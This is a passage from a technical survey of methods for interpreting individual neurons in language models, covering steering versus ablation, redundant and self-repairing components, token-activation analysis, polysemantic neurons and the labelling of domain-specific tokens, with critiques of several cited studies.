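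Gains on other tasks were small at best. Raising the activations of a language's own neurons changed average accuracy by −0.8 to +1.3 points, depending on the model and the benchmark. Raising those of another language's neurons lowered it by 1.4 to 7.2 points on the two commonsense-reasoning benchmarks.

Mondal and colleagues had tried something similar with models fine-tuned on English examples of a task. While testing the models in other languages, they overwrote the test language's neurons with their mean or 90th-percentile values on Wikipedia text. The 24 results on XNLI ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 13.1. On XQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers rose by as much as five points, but in one case it fell from 56% to 3%. The neurons they overwrote were gate values, so some information about the input still got through.

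### Steering is different from being needed

Raising a neuron's activation tests whether the neuron can push the output in some direction, while removing it tests whether the model depends on it. A neuron can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose that each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the next word is Spanish, and that the activation is normally 0.5 higher on Spanish text than on other text. Removing that difference would lower the log-odds by only 0.05, which would hardly matter in the middle of a Spanish paragraph. Raising the activation by 50 would add 5 to the log-odds and multiply the odds of a Spanish word by almost 150.

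Experiments on other parts of language models have found the same gap. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examines directions in the residual stream that earlier researchers had used to make models decline to answer. The original steering added a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector itself, which pushed the activations far outside their natural range. When the researchers instead swapped in values that occur on real inputs, they reproduced little of the behaviour. They conclude that steering tests control over a behaviour, and that separate tests are needed to show whether the model uses the feature.

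Successful steering isn't good evidence of where a behaviour is located. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for the best edit at each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads to make a model more truthful. Five of the heads worked as well as the ones researchers had carefully selected, although none of the five was a good indicator of whether a statement was true. Amplification experiments therefore need random neurons as a control, just as ablations do, and the random neurons should be amplified just as strongly.

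Conversely, a neuron may provide something the model needs without giving an experimenter a useful way to change the model's behaviour. Removing a neuron that helps to carry a digit could ruin a sum, but doubling its activation wouldn't make the model better at addition. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) reports a similar case with sign errors in mathematics. The researchers could locate where models commit to a minus sign, but steering there couldn't separate the wrong minus signs from the right ones.

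## Why ablation can miss neurons that a domain uses

Ablating neurons that a domain uses can still do little harm, because other neurons carry the same information, later layers make up for the loss, or the score is too coarse to show the damage. The damage matrix then has a small number on its diagonal, just as it would if the domain didn't use the neurons.

### When either of two neurons is enough

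Suppose neurons A and B both detect chemistry text, and later layers predict chemical terms well as long as at least one of the two is active. Removing either neuron alone leaves the loss on chemistry at 2.0 nats, because the other still provides the signal. Removing both raises the loss to 2.6 nats. An experimenter who removed only one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters for chemistry.

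Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. In an AND gate, the model needs both inputs, and in an ADDER each input makes its own contribution. Here is the damage in nats if A and B form each kind of gate:

| Removed | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

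The joint damage is the same in all three columns, but the single ablations add up to 0, 1.2 and 0.6 nats.

Gradient-based selection can also miss A and B. Changing either neuron has no effect while the other is active, so both score zero. Selecting neurons by activation would find both, since both are active on chemistry text.

In practice the overlap may be only partial. In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) studied facts in two multilingual models. In their example, a fact has ten associated neurons. Suppressing only neurons 1 and 2, or only neurons 3, 4 and 5, barely lowers the probability of the right answer, but suppressing all five lowers it a lot. They call such neurons "degenerate" rather than redundant because each group may also store other facts, which deleting that group could damage.

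Testing every subset of $n$ neurons takes about $2^n$ ablations. Chen, Cao and colleagues therefore tested only pairs, and only pairs of neurons that caused little harm when ablated individually. This is feasible for the handful of neurons associated with one fact, but Llama-2-7B has about 62 billion pairs of neurons. Testing pairs is also insufficient when any one of three neurons is enough to preserve the model's performance. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger groups.

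### Sets and their missing members

Ablating a whole candidate set avoids the problem only if the set includes every neuron that can perform the function. If the set is the top 1% of neurons, and A is in it but B ranks just below the cutoff, ablating the set still does no damage because B can still perform the function. This could easily happen, since the selection depends partly on which documents are sampled. A looser cutoff would include B, but ablating more neurons also does more general damage.

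Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove a known set first and then look for components that have become more important. With the damage $D$ as defined earlier, and leaving out the domain, the growth in importance of a neuron $u$ after removing a set $S$ is

$$\text{growth}(u) = \big[D(S \cup \{u\}) - D(S)\big] - D(\{u\})$$

If $S$ contains only neuron A, the growth for B is 0.6 nats in the OR gate, zero in the ADDER and −0.6 in the AND gate. Gong and colleagues measure the change in the whole output distribution rather than the loss. They also prove that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model aren't always enough to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

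They tested the method on attention heads in GPT-2-small, with a task Li and Janson also used, in which the model works out who receives something. Three heads are largely responsible for supplying the name. Removing them changed the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

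Ranking heads by growth identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced. An experimenter could look for a domain's backup neurons in the same way, by removing the domain's candidate set and then testing the remaining neurons, probably in blocks because there are too many to test individually.

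### Neurons for relations between facts

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how damage grows with the number of neurons ablated. The researchers looked for neurons associated with 12 relations, such as that between a company and its chief executive, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. They scored each neuron by how well its average output separated prompts about one relation from prompts about others, and took the top 3,000. They count the outputs of all three weight matrices in a feed-forward block as neurons, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of the 835,584 in the smaller model.

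They zeroed each set and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation, with different subjects. Accuracy fell for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. They then varied the set size from 10 to 50,000. In the smaller model, zeroing 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50% on which constellation a star belongs to. Accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after they zeroed 50,000. A test with only one set size could therefore find clear damage for one relation and miss it for another.

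Average accuracy on the other relations changed little until the sets reached 3,000 to 10,000 neurons. With larger sets, the damage became less specific, and removing 50,000 neurons for company headquarters reduced accuracy on every relation to nearly zero.

The most direct evidence of redundancy comes from 103 questions that the smaller model answered correctly without the top 1,000 neurons but not without the top 3,000. When Liu and colleagues removed only the other 2,000 neurons, the model still answered 78 of these questions correctly. For those 78, the model needed at least one of the two groups of neurons, but either was enough.

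An OR gate would produce this result, but so could an ADDER when the score is accuracy. Suppose the right answer leads its nearest rival by 1.0 logit (the model's raw score for a token), and each group of neurons contributes 0.6 of that lead. Removing one group leaves a lead of 0.4, so the answer stays the same. Removing both puts the right answer 0.2 behind. Measuring the lead would distinguish the two cases, because removing one group would hardly change the lead in an OR gate.

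How well the model knows a fact may matter too. Liu and colleagues counted how often each fact's subject and object appeared together in a large public corpus. Facts that survived the removal of 3,000 neurons were generally more common than those that did not, although the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model. If common facts are more robust, a test made of well-known facts could understate how much a domain uses its neurons.

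Removing neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers rose after the removal of 5 of the 11 other sets. Removing the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in that model but harmed them in the larger one. Each question is worth two percentage points, so small gains may be due to chance. But if some neurons do interfere with a domain, a candidate set could contain both helpful and harmful ones, and removing them together might do little net damage.

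### Later layers that compensate

In the OR gate, B behaves the same whether or not A is present. But other parts of a model can change what they do after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one attention layer or feed-forward block at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts.

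They compared two measures of importance. A layer's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. One can calculate it by applying the model's final conversion from residual stream to token scores to that layer's output alone. The total effect is the change in the same logit when the layer is gone and all later layers are free to respond:

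$$\text{loss in logit} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation}$$

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers may also depend on the missing output, which would make the total effect larger. After the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 added more to the preferred token's logit, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 1.0 would appear to contribute only 0.3. The compensation was never complete on average.

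An earlier theory was that models learn to compensate for missing parts because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate for the ablation of single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. Part of the compensation was a side effect of normalisation. Before computing token scores, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up the remaining contributions. If the correct token has a logit of 10, a rescaling factor of 1.02 adds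 0.2. By a rough estimate, rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zeroing can change the size of the stream more than other replacements do, so the choice of replacement affects the compensation as well as the damage.

### How general compensation is

Recent work suggests that much of the apparent response to damage already happens in the intact model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled down a layer's output, the next layer opposed it less, in nearly direct proportion. When they removed the output entirely, some layers wrote in the direction of the missing output. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern. Since GPT-2 has well-documented backup heads, correction between neighbouring layers can't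 explain all self-repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) reach a similar conclusion for individual neurons in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two "core" neurons accounting for 53–57% of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then tested 81 later neurons and other directions whose output vectors are associated with words for truth or falsity. As they weakened the core signal, 52 of the 81 opposed the verdict less or supported it more, and 16 did the reverse. The changes were roughly proportional to the lost signal, with no threshold at which a backup switched on. The researchers conclude that ablation reduces opposition that was already there. They studied only one task and chose directions likely to be relevant to it, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere.

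If a neuron adds 1.0 to the correct answer's logit and a later neuron cancels 0.7 of it, removing the first neuron lowers that logit by only 0.3. Ablation correctly measures how necessary the neuron is but understates how much it contributes directly, so whether the result is a false negative depends on which of the two is being tested.

Other studies suggest that the amount of compensation depends on the model and its training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that compensation for one attention head grew as the researchers fine-tuned the model on the head's task. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found self-repair in models that make predictions from tables of data, but one of them, TabPFN 2.5, usually did not repair damage to its early layers.

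Uneven compensation across domains can also distort a test of specificity. Suppose a set of neurons directly reduces the loss by 0.5 nats on chemistry and 0.1 on law. If later layers compensate for 80% of the ablation's direct effect on chemistry and none of it on law, ablation raises the loss by 0.1 nats in both, and the neurons look unspecific. Repeating the ablation with later components fixed at their outputs from the intact model can check for this. When Gong and colleagues fixed the backup heads they had found in this way, performance on the names task fell sharply. Fixing components also puts the model in an unnatural state, so it is best to report the results both with and without it.

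### Damage that the score does not register

If the right answer to a two-option question leads by 2.0 logits, its probability is 88%. An ablation that cuts the lead to 0.5 lowers the probability to 62% and raises the loss by 0.35 nats, but accuracy doesn't change. Damage concentrated on a few tokens can also have little effect on the average loss. Suppose some neurons help only with the names of elements, which make up 1% of a chemistry text. Removing those neurons might raise the loss by 2 nats on each name, but the average would rise by only 0.02.

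Opposite changes can also cancel. Ahmad and colleagues place any replacement value $v$ on a scale:

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the neuron's activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer minus its activation on the original, and $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations. A value of 1 leaves the signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, zeroing gives −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. The model gets worse at recognising the true statement and better at rejecting the false one, so the average damage could be near zero even for an important neuron.

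### Large internal changes with small changes in accuracy

Huo and colleagues report a wide gap between how much ablation changed the internal state of two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, and how much it changed their accuracy. For each of five image domains, they zeroed the selected neurons in the image encoder, the language model and the module connecting them, first separately and then together. They tested the model only on that domain and measured how far the final hidden state moved, as a percentage of its original length.

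These are the results of removing a domain's neurons from all three parts, with the hidden-state change from removing the same number of random neurons in brackets:

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT score | LLaVA-NeXT hidden-state change | InstructBLIP score | InstructBLIP hidden-state change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 → 73.5 | 17.2% (8.4%) | 66.1 → 68.6 | 8.0% (5.1%) |
| Medicine | 34.4 → 34.5 | 31.0% (18.9%) | 28.1 → 30.9 | 24.8% (8.2%) |
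| Driving | 20.6 → 24.2 | 35.7% (16.0%) | 20.6 → 18.0 | 12.8% (8.6%) |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 → 38.5 | 49.9% (32.8%) | 34.7 → 33.6 | 26.6% (9.9%) |
| Documents | 59.2 → 57.0 | 46.8% (21.8%) | 24.0 → 23.8 | 29.0% (14.9%) |

Ablation changed hidden states by up to about 50%, but no score fell by more than 4.0 points. Some scores rose, including InstructBLIP's medical score, which increased by 4.5 points when only the language model's medical neurons were removed. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models fail to make full use of domain-specific information.

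That's possible, but redundancy, compensation and coarse scores could each produce the same pattern. A large change in the hidden state also may not affect the answer. In both systems, the language model's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so a shift in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along any particular direction. A random shift half as long as the state would therefore typically move it by less than 1% of its length along the direction that separates two answers. Removing random neurons changed the hidden state between a third and two thirds as much as removing the domain neurons did, so much of the change may have little to do with the domain. Huo and colleagues don't report accuracy after removing random neurons, which would show whether even a four-point fall is unusual.

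Removing the driving neurons from LLaVA-NeXT's connecting module changed the hidden states by 0.0%, yet the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. If the final hidden states are the same, the answers should be too. Noise in the automatic judge that graded the driving answers could explain the rise, but a mismatched baseline seems more likely, because the same kind of ablation left the other four scores unchanged. Removing the driving neurons from the language model, or from all three parts, also gave 24.2. The intact model's score of 20.6 is identical to InstructBLIP's, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the correct baseline is 24.2, removing all the driving neurons had no effect on the score.

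The remote-sensing results are also hard to reconcile. Removing those neurons from LLaVA-NeXT's language model changed the hidden states by only 0.02% but lowered the score by 1.5 points. The hidden-state measurements and the scores may come from different conditions, which would undermine the comparison behind the claim that the models underuse domain information.

In a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT, driving scores fell after every ablation instead of rising. Removing neurons from the language model alone caused the largest fall in any domain, lowering the remote-sensing score by 5.9 points. Removing them from all three parts of the model lowered it by only 4.0 points. This model's everyday, medical and remote-sensing scores are all consistent with a test of 201 questions. If the test was that size, the 5.9-point fall represents 12 fewer correct answers, and each remote-sensing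 score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

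## Which tokens activate a neuron

Token analysis examines the text that activates a neuron. It might show that a supposed medical neuron responds only to the word "patient", or that it responds just as strongly to dates. Unlike ablation, it doesn't rely on a fall in performance, which redundancy or compensation can hide, but it can't show that the model needs the neuron.

### The procedure

1. Assemble a corpus from many domains, including some that have nothing to do with the claim.
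2. Run the model on it and record the neuron's activation at every position, along with the token, the preceding text, the position number and the domain.
3. Discard the special token that marks the start of each text.
4. For each token type, count how often it occurs and how often the neuron is active on it, and add up the activations.

If $x_n$ is the token at position $n$ of the corpus and $a_n$ is the neuron's activation there, the total for token type $t$ is

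$$A_t = \sum_{n:\,x_n = t} |a_n|$$

Taking the absolute value keeps negative activations, which are common in gated models, from cancelling positive ones. Totalling the two signs separately is also useful. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of neurons whose activations are negative in one language and positive in the others, and of neurons whose activations are positive in every language but larger in one. The activation-entropy method missed all of these neurons because it only counts how often the gate is above zero.

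The start token can account for most of a neuron's activations. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found this for many neurons in *Neurons in Large Language Models* and excluded the token from their analysis. They also found neurons that are active only at certain positions, regardless of the text. If the legal texts in a corpus are long judgments and the medical ones are short questions, a neuron that is active only after position 500 will look like a legal neuron.

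Recording the preceding text matters because a unit may respond to a token only in certain contexts. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes one that stayed at zero for an entire test vocabulary but became active when "Despite" was part of the context. (It was a sparse-autoencoder feature, a direction that a separate network extracts from a model's activations, and not a neuron.)

Some researchers rank tokens by average activation instead of total. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single tokens and short sequences. Averaging avoids the total's bias towards common tokens, but it can rank rare tokens too high. A token that occurs once with an activation of 9 outranks one that averages 8 over a thousand occurrences, so the ranking needs a minimum number of occurrences.

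### Top examples, samples and the whole distribution

Suppose a neuron gives these results on a corpus of a million tokens. The numbers are invented.

| Tokens | Occurrences | Times active | Mean activation when active | Total activation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of chemicals | 1,000 | 900 | 5.0 | 4,500 | 15% |
| Hyphens | 20,000 | 8,000 | 1.5 | 12,000 | 40% |
| Digits | 30,000 | 6,000 | 1.0 | 6,000 | 20% |
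| All others | 949,000 | 7,500 | 1.0 | 7,500 | 25% |

The neuron's 20 strongest activations, between 9 and 12, are all on names of chemicals, and no other token activates it above 6. But 85% of its total activation comes from other tokens, so an experimenter who read only the top 20 examples would mistake it for a chemistry neuron. It may respond to strings that mix letters, digits and hyphens, which would include chemical names, part numbers and dates.

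Sampling from every level of activation would reveal the hyphens and digits. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) does this with bands 0.5 wide. With six bands of width 2, from 0 to 12, the top three would contain only chemistry, so a sample with equal numbers from each band would be at least half chemistry. To estimate what the neuron mostly does, one has to weight each band by its total activation.

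The whole token distribution gives the 15% directly, but it can make a rare trigger easy to miss. A token that occurs three times in a million hardly affects any total, even if it activates the neuron more than any other token. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) recommends looking for such exceptions in text where the neuron should be inactive, among the examples that activate it most strongly. One can also feed the model individual tokens in short templates. *From Input to Output* reports a feature whose strongest token in that test was "endforeach", a programming keyword that appeared in none of the feature's stored examples.

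Gurnee and colleagues also found a real case similar to the invented one, in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of one neuron's 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". On a wider range of text, the neuron was active on many unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". The strongest activations alone would make the neuron seem much more specific than it is.

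The result also depends on how many top examples are checked. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) counts a feature as single-token if, among other conditions, one token accounts for at least 60% of its top examples. In GPT-2 small, 219 features qualified when their top 5 examples were checked, and 164 when their top 10 were.

### Coverage and share

Two numbers describe how closely a neuron follows a token. Coverage is how often the neuron is active when the token is present:

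$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\text{occurrences of } t \text{ with the neuron active}}{\text{all occurrences of } t}$$

Share is how much of the neuron's activity the token explains:

$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{A_t}{\sum_u A_u}$$

The sum runs over all token types $u$. Some researchers count active positions instead of summing activations, which can change the answer a lot. Chemical names account for 15% of the invented neuron's total activation but only 4% of its active positions (900 of 22,400).

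Coverage and share can also be computed for groups of tokens. Chemical names have a coverage of 90% and a share of 15%, so the neuron is active on nearly all of them, but most of its activations are on other tokens. A neuron that is active only on "acid" would instead give chemical vocabulary a share of 100% but very low coverage, because it is inactive on every other chemical word. Low coverage of a single token suggests that the neuron also depends on context, which can be tested by comparing its activations on that token across domains.

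A group of tokens' share of the activation depends on the mix of text in the corpus. If the corpus had ten times as many chemical names and everything else stayed the same, their total would be 45,000 out of 70,500, and their share would rise from 15% to 64%. Coverage would still be 90%. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the tokens are. Chemical names make up 0.1% of the original corpus but have 15% of the activation, which is 150 times their proportional amount, so the neuron strongly favours chemistry even though chemistry accounts for little of its activity.

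A neuron can score well as a classifier for a domain on a balanced dataset even if most of its activations occur outside that domain. Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the titles of scientific papers from a single neuron's activation. One neuron reached an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Nearly all the rest were on section titles, so "titles" would have been a better label than "paper titles".

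An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron is active on 98% of title tokens and 0.1% of other tokens. In a sample of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 other tokens, it is active on 980 title tokens and about one other token, which gives an F1 of 0.99. In a million tokens of ordinary text that include 1,000 title tokens, it is active on 980 title tokens and 999 other tokens, so title tokens account for just under half of its activations.

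A thorough check looks for tokens that activate a neuron without fitting its proposed description, and for tokens that fit the description without activating it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examines a feature that seems to respond when a word that was followed by "board" earlier in the text appears again. The researchers wrote a simple rule to detect these cases and compared it with the feature at all levels of activation. Only the weakest activations often failed to match the rule. The researchers then searched a million tokens for cases that the feature had missed, found 68, and read them all. In many of them, the text more strongly suggested repeating a different word.

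### Neurons that detect one word

Voita and colleagues looked for neurons with both high coverage and high share in Meta's OPT models, which have between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use ReLU, a function that outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so whether a neuron is active is never in doubt. (In gated models the activation is rarely exactly zero, and the experimenter has to pick a threshold.) On more than five million tokens of encyclopedia text, mathematics, forum posts and code, they kept a neuron as a token detector if it met these conditions:

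- Between one and five token types account for at least 95% of its activations.
- Among those, only tokens on which the neuron is active at least 95% of the time count as detected.
- The detected tokens together still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its feed-forward neurons. Most detect variants of one word. For example, one responds to "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", and another to "weather" and "Weather". The detectors are in the first half of the network, and each layer mostly detects different tokens from the layers before it. Together they cover more than 10,000 token types.

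A neuron that detects particular tokens can easily look like a domain neuron. Suppose a neuron fires only on forms of "school", which make up 2% of the tokens in education text and 0.02% in each of three other domains. The neuron is then a hundred times as active on education, and its domain share, the measure Armstrong and colleagues use, is 2 / (2 + 3 × 0.02), or 97%, even though it doesn't respond to words like "teacher", "exam" or "university". Detectors for very common words can also look domain-specific, depending on the comparison domains. Voita and colleagues also found a detector for "he", "him" and "himself", which would look like a fiction neuron if fiction were compared with code and mathematics.

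The entropy method usually excludes neurons that detect a single word, because a "school" neuron is active on only 2% of education tokens, far below the method's threshold. Methods based on average activation have no such threshold, though background activity in gated models can hide a detector from them. If the "school" neuron had an activation of size 2 on its own tokens and 0.05 on all others, its domain share would fall from 97% to about 37%. So even though Armstrong and colleagues found no neuron above 60% in their school subjects, there could still be neurons that detect a single subject word.

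Some neurons never activate on the available text. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero on over 20 million tokens. Such a neuron may be useless, or it may respond to something too rare to appear in the corpus.

### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of input. One common explanation is that models need to represent more features than they have neurons, so features share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues describe three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security", though each also responds to many other phrases. Any of those phrases might strongly activate one of the three, but only "social security" reliably activates all of them, so adding their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else.

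A neuron can contribute to recognising chemistry even if it activates mostly on unrelated tokens. Ablating it would remove all of its functions at once, which is one source of damage to the model's performance outside chemistry.

The number of meanings researchers find in a neuron depends on which activations they examine. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had language models describe what each neuron's strongest-activating examples had in common and then group the descriptions. They found an average of about 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models. Including weaker activations could add more concepts, but the language models may also have split one concept into several. In image networks, earlier work judged 31% of units polysemantic based on their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of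 neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) puts the figure at about 85% when activations of all levels are included.

A neuron's weaker activations can also come from a different topic than its strongest ones. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted news stories by the value of single coordinates of a layer's output in Llama-3.2-3B. For one coordinate, middling values came with stories about computer chips, and high values with stories that mixed technology and business, such as pricing plans for Wi-Fi. This result serves mainly as an illustration, because they print only three stories for each level and the coordinates are not feed-forward neurons.

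### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that a single dataset can be badly misleading. BERT is an older Google model that produces vectors for text instead of continuing it. They ran BERT on about 625,000 sentences from four datasets, took the last layer's 768-coordinate summary vector for each sentence, and treated each coordinate as a neuron. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences from each dataset with the highest values.

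On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events and began with a date. On novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set looked coherent, so anyone who saw only one would have been confident in a wrong explanation. Across four datasets, the neurons studied had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

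Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. Each dataset covers a narrow and different part of the language, so the sentences with the highest values are quite different from one dataset to another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so sentences at the extreme end of a direction tend to resemble each other, even if the direction has nothing to do with what they share. And people see patterns that aren't there. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of randomly chosen sets of ten sentences.

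The strongest evidence for the second reason is that both annotators found patterns in the top sentences for 82% of random directions, which mix all the coordinates, and for 80% of neurons. A coherent list of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

They also looked beyond the top ten by dividing each dataset into fifths by a neuron's value and checking whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single dataset, 23–30% of pairs of neuron and token showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. Some neurons follow the same tokens in every dataset, but most of the patterns in one dataset don't carry over to the rest.

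"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing every explanation on several datasets. This is especially important for domain neurons, because studying a neuron only on medical text will produce a medical explanation. The illusion may be weaker in feed-forward neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes a neuron more likely to be meaningful than a random direction. However, the Pythia neuron with the German examples was a feed-forward neuron.

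### Deciding which tokens belong to a domain

To say that chemistry has 15% of a neuron's activation, someone has to decide which tokens are chemistry. The simplest way is to compare frequencies. *OLMoE* (2024), a study of a mixture-of-experts model, notes that domains usually have distinctive word distributions, so the comparison should find plenty of candidates. If token $t$ occurs $c_{t,d}$ times in the domain's text and $c_{t,o}$ times in an equal amount of other text, then

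$$r_t = \frac{c_{t,d} + 1}{c_{t,o} + 1}$$

Adding one to each count stops rare tokens from dominating. If "enzyme" occurs 299 times in biology and twice elsewhere, its ratio is 100, while a token that occurs once in biology and never elsewhere gets only 2. The cut-off is arbitrary. The ratio also reflects every difference between the two samples, not just their subject. If the biology text consists of multiple-choice questions and the other text doesn't, the letters of the answer options will count as biology tokens. The choice of other text matters too, since "cell" stands out more against novels than against reports on prisons or batteries.

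Another method is to label tokens by meaning. Standard tools for labelling names of people and places don't have classes for biology or mathematics, and they can't handle fragments such as "kary" from "eukaryotic". In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) therefore had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort lists of tokens into categories such as domain term, number, punctuation and common word. But each prompt named the domain under study and told the model to prioritise that domain's category whenever a token was relevant. A word like "energy" could then count as biology in one run and chemistry in another, which raises the domain's percentage in both. It would be fairer to offer all the domains at once, without saying which one is being tested.

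Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, define a domain token by what happens without it. If $\mathcal{T}(S)$ is the model's loss on a text $S$, token $s_i$ is domain-specific when

$$\big|\mathcal{T}(S) - \mathcal{T}(S \setminus s_i)\big| \ge \epsilon$$

Here $S \setminus s_i$ is the text with that token removed, and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. Removing tokens one at a time is slow, so they estimate each token's importance as the length of the elementwise product of its input vector and the gradient of the loss. They then label a fixed proportion of each text, between 15% and 50%, as domain-specific.

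This definition finds important tokens, but they need not be specific to a domain. Removing "not" from a biology question could change the loss a great deal, even though "not" isn't a biological term. Because the definition uses the absolute value of the change, it also includes tokens whose removal improves the predictions. It also selects a fixed 15% of tokens, even from a text with no technical words. Requiring a high frequency ratio as well would remove many of the general words.

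Labelling a fixed 15% of tokens as domain-specific also affects which experts the researchers select. They score each expert in a mixture-of-experts model by multiplying how often the domain's text uses it by the fraction of its tokens that are domain-specific minus the fraction that are common. For a typical expert, that difference is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70. Multiplying it by a lower frequency gives a score closer to zero, so among such experts the rarely used ones rank higher. Giving more weight to the top-ranked expert still improved mathematics scores in all ten models tested. This suggests that the chosen experts can help with mathematics, but it doesn't show that the tokens used to choose them were mathematical.

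### A dimension that follows the topic

Roh and colleagues used their labels to study residual-stream dimensions. A dimension differs from a feed-forward neuron because it collects contributions from every neuron and attention head that writes to it. They picked dimensions with unusually large values and, for each one, listed the 100 tokens with the highest average activation across layers.

In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, dimension 334 ranked first on high-school mathematics questions, and 53% of its top 100 tokens were mathematical. The share of top tokens that matched the subject was 84% on biology questions, 64% on chemistry questions, and 44% on computer-science questions. Roh and colleagues conclude that the dimension marks the current topic, whatever it is. With only the mathematics questions, one might have called it a mathematics dimension. Much as in the BERT study,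 the label would have depended on the dataset, though here one explanation fits all four results.

The top 100 also exaggerates how much the dimension depends on topic. Its average size on biology questions was about 115. In one question about fats, it reached 147 on "biology" and 148 on "lipids", but also 121 on "the" and 118 on "questions". If a fifth of the tokens were biological and averaged 135, and the rest averaged 110, the biological tokens would account for 23% of the total, hardly more than their 20% share of the text. The dimension is large on almost every token and only a little larger on topic words, but that small difference is enough for topic words to fill a list of top tokens.

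Dimension 2106 looks like a better candidate for a biology-specific dimension. On biology questions, 73% of its top tokens were biological, including "ATP" and "phosphorylation", while on mathematics questions most were general words. Roh and colleagues interpret this as a loss of domain focus, but mathematics questions contain few biological words, so most of the top 100 tokens there would have to be other words. Pooling the questions from all subjects and comparing activations on one scale would show whether general words activate the dimension nearly as much as biological ones.

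## Which predictions a neuron changes

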